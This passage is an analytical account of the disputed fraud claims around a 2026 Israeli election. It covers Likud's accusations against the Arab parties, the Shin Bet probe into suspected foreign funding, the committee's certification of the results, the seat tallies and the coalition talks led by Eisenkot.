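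The evidence became stronger the next day, when Kahan reported FakeReporter's finding. The BBC, an organisation from outside Israel, also investigated, and Sky News Arabia summarised its investigation. The BBC's work will have persuaded few people on the Israeli right, where many regard the broadcaster as hostile.

*Netanyahu's Likud accuses Arab parties of election fraud, demands police probe* (Azulay, 2026) includes a genuine photograph by Herzl Yosef of long lines outside a polling station in Segev Shalom, a Bedouin town in the south. Ynetnews published it that day, 48 minutes before its Hebrew sister site ran Kahan's headline about queues "that never were". At least one Arab town therefore had the kind of crowding that Channel 14 described. EconoTimes illustrated the accusation against Netanyahu with an AI-generated portrait of him, labelled as such.

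Outlets also differed over the word "racist". Reuters attributed it to Arab politicians, while the headline on Graham-Harrison's article used "racist scare tactics" without attribution. On the left, Zoubi (2026) argued in the +972 Magazine article *How Ben Gvir and Smotrich helped drive historic Arab voter turnout* that the far right had brought national politics into every Arab home. By that account, government hostility led Arab citizens to vote, the opposite of the effect the Joint List had feared the picture would have.

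Within two days, the picture was only a small part of the story. In *After losing his majority, Netanyahu tries to delegitimize election results*, an article for the American site Axios, Ravid (2026) focused on whether Netanyahu would accept the result. He wrote that half of Netanyahu's election-day posts had cast suspicion on Arab turnout, but did not mention the picture.

### From high turnout to a "stolen" election

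On election day, Netanyahu used Arab turnout to alarm his supporters. After the polls closed, some of them began to treat the turnout as evidence of a crime. In its warning of 28 October, FakeReporter said Netanyahu's son Yair was among the main people spreading the claim that turnout in Arab towns was "illogical".

Very high turnout is a reason to check a polling station, because ballot stuffing raises turnout. But enthusiasm raises it too, and even Sakhnin's 86.8% was not impossible. National turnout was 77.98%, and 86% of the 4,800 people eligible to vote at Israel's diplomatic missions had done so earlier in October. To tell fraud from enthusiasm, officials have to compare the envelopes in the box with the list of people who voted there.

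Likud officially made the accusation on 28 October, writing on X that Arab parties "that support terrorism" had stolen the election through bribery, threats, violence, forgery and the use of prohibited software to mobilise voters. Azulay reports that the party promised to give hundreds of testimonies and other evidence to the police, the elections committee and the Shin Bet, the domestic security agency. The party said that several people had entered voting booths together, that some had voted under more than one identity, and that the number of envelopes did not always match the number of voters.

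Azulay's list of Likud's evidence does not include the allegation that right-wing slips were spoiled, which Netanyahu had shared a day earlier. The final count did not support it. Nationwide, 25,971 votes (0.45%) were invalid, compared with 29,851 in 2022, when far fewer people voted. Even if all of this year's invalid votes had been sabotaged right-wing votes, they would not have amounted to one seat. The figure excludes damaged slips that counters accepted, but no party lost votes because of those.

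Likud's most concrete evidence was the arrests in the Ra'am vote-buying case. Police seized tens of thousands of shekels in cash, according to Azulay. Even 100,000 shekels would buy only 500 votes at 200 shekels each, and a seat in this election took about 44,900 votes. Ravid reported that the police said they had no evidence that anyone had stolen the election.

For the election to have been "stolen" by fraud, most of the 838,475 votes for the two Arab lists would have to be fraudulent. Netanyahu's bloc would reach 61 seats only if about 669,000 of those votes, or four in every five, were struck out. If the cancelled votes happened to push both lists below the electoral threshold, the number would be about 500,000.

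On 29 October, Channel 12 obtained a letter in which Sohlberg ordered the head of the Shin Bet to investigate suspected foreign interference and report within a week. Israeli media identified the country as Qatar and said it was suspected of channelling money to one of the Arab parties to raise turnout. Netanyahu called the suspected fraud an "earthquake" and alleged that foreign entities had bribed voters, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Netanyahu Calls Suspected Election Fraud an ‘Earthquake’, Cites CEC* (2026). Qatar denied the allegation, as did Turkey, which Likud had also accused of paying for efforts to bring out Arab voters.

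This was more serious than anything Likud had raised the day before, because the request came from a judge whom parts of the right had accused of bias against them. The Shin Bet had also handled it awkwardly. According to Ravid, the agency had the intelligence weeks before the vote, yet its director, a Netanyahu appointee, told an election-day press conference that the election was "safe and secure". He briefed Netanyahu the next day, and Eisenkot only after the letter had leaked.

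However, foreign funding of a turnout drive would not make the votes fraudulent. If Qatar did pay to bring Arab citizens to the polls, somebody may have broken the law on party funding, but those citizens were still entitled to vote. The Shin Bet said its investigation was narrow and that nobody should use it to cast suspicion on an entire sector of society. Likud said again that the election had been stolen, and told Zionist parties not to work with the Arab parties on replacing the Knesset speaker or forming a government.

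Ravid thought the campaign's purpose was to scare the opposition away from cooperating with Arab parties. Some in the opposition feared that Netanyahu wanted to stop the results from being certified. Eisenkot called for an immediate and thorough investigation but insisted that the new Knesset be sworn in on time.

The committee certified the results on schedule. On 4 November, at the end of its polling-station checks, it announced that the results "accurately reflect the will of the voters" and that it had reviewed every complaint from the parties, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Election body rejects Netanyahu claims*. Al-Monitor's *Israel election commission rejects Netanyahu charges of fraud* (2026) gave a similar account of the announcement. Hürriyet Daily News mentions no Shin Bet conclusion about foreign money, so the committee's statement is best read as a response to the claims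 about polling stations.

Fifteen members of the full committee voted to approve the results, two voted against and 14 abstained. The vote was less close than it looks, because most members represent parties, and abstaining let them avoid both endorsing and opposing the result. The Likud and Shas representatives on the smaller panel that voted first also abstained, a mild response from Likud, which had been telling the public the election was stolen.

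Likud stood by the claim. The Jerusalem Post's *Likud official alleges thousands of claims of election fraud uninvestigated* (2026) reports that the party's election integrity director said Likud had documented more than 1,200 complaints from polling stations in the Arab sector. This contradicts the committee's statement that it had reviewed everything the parties submitted, unless Likud gathered many of the complaints later. The number of complaints is also a poor guide to the number of false votes. To account for even one seat, the 1,200 complaints would have to involve about 37 false votes each.

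The arrests caused a separate dispute. N12, Channel 12's news site, published a report linking the prime minister's office to them. The office called the report false and said that its chief of staff, Ido Norden, had only put a source with criminal information in touch with the police. The Jerusalem Post's *Opposition accuses Benjamin Netanyahu of ‘blood libel’ over Ra’am Election Day arrests* sets out both sides. Yousef Jabareen, who leads the Joint List, called the affair a "despicable blood libel", a reference to the medieval lie that Jews murdered Christian children. On 15 November, Netanyahu threatened to sue for libel, probably over N12's report.

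By the office's own account, Netanyahu's chief of staff helped bring the information to the police. That does not make the suspicions against the arrested men false. But Netanyahu's party, Likud, then cited the arrests as proof that the Arab parties had stolen the election, and its statement, as Azulay reports it, did not mention the chief of staff's role.

### The result

Netanyahu's bloc won 53 seats, 11 fewer than in 2022, and Likud fell from 32 to 27. Eisenkot's Yashar won 21, and the four Jewish opposition parties won 48 in total. The Joint List won 11 and Ra'am eight, together a record for Arab parties and slightly more than the exit polls had predicted.

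Netanyahu denied that this was a defeat. He said that most of the "Zionist public" had voted for right-wing parties and ruled out a coalition with the Arab lists. His argument does not depend on a claim of fraud. Without the two Arab lists, his bloc won 49.4% of the vote, just short of a majority, and 51.4% with Ofer Winter's party, which missed the threshold. But the argument works only if Arab citizens' votes do not count towards choosing a government, and Israeli law gives them the same weight as anyone else's. An aide to Ben-Gvir explained the result to reporters by saying that "the people of Israel are stupid."

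Likud lost seats and Arab turnout rose sharply, but these results do not show that the election-day posts failed. Without the posts, Likud might have won 26 seats, or 28.

The posts may also have brought out some Likud voters, angered some Arab citizens into voting and persuaded others that their votes were not needed. A national total cannot separate these opposite effects. Zoubi's article and the first-time voters whom Al-Monitor interviewed point to anger at the government as a reason for the high Arab turnout, but that anger had built up over years. On election day, the picture competed for attention with Netanyahu's other posts, the cars playing the call to prayer and every other party's appeals.

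Turnout stood at 55.7% at 4 p.m., so roughly 1.6 million people voted after that. If the crowd picture appeared at about that time, one in every 36 of those late voters would have had to turn out because of it and vote Likud for the party to win one more seat. That would be a very large effect for a single post. Several smaller appeals with the same message might together have had that effect, but nobody could then say how much the picture contributed.

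It would be difficult to find similar voters who had not seen the posts to use as a comparison, because Netanyahu published the posts to the whole country at once and news sites soon repeated them. Comparing turnout between towns would not solve this, because right-wing towns differ from others in many ways and their residents were hearing from Likud all day.

### The coalition talks

The new Knesset was sworn in on 10 November, so the opposition's worst fear did not come true. By then President Isaac Herzog had asked Eisenkot to form a government. Both Arab lists had recommended him, bringing his support to 67 members. The Joint List said it would back his government without joining it.

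Relying on Arab lawmakers was still difficult for parts of Eisenkot's camp. Eisenkot had required Ra'am to regard Hamas as a terrorist organisation before coalition talks, and on 28 November Abbas said on Channel 12 that it did. On 2 December Bennett announced that he would not sit in a government with members of the Joint List. His own party's lawmakers broke with him the next day. Likud had spent the year warning against such cooperation, and its pressure may have influenced Bennett, but he also had his own right-wing voters to consider.

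On 6 December Eisenkot told Herzog that he had formed a government, which the Knesset still had to approve. The speaker must schedule a sitting within seven days of notifying the members, according to Globes' *Eisenkot tells President Herzog he has formed a gov’t* (2026). Six lawmakers who had left Bennett said they would support the government, while Bennett's own vote depended on its make-up.

Arab votes had secured Eisenkot's nomination, but he was trying to depend on them less. He promised new elections if a government relying on the Arab parties could not broaden its base, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Election 2026 Live Updates* (2026). One possible partner was United Torah Judaism, an ultra-Orthodox party with seven seats from Netanyahu's bloc, but its spiritual leaders seemed unlikely to agree that night. Netanyahu remained caretaker prime minister until the Knesset voted.
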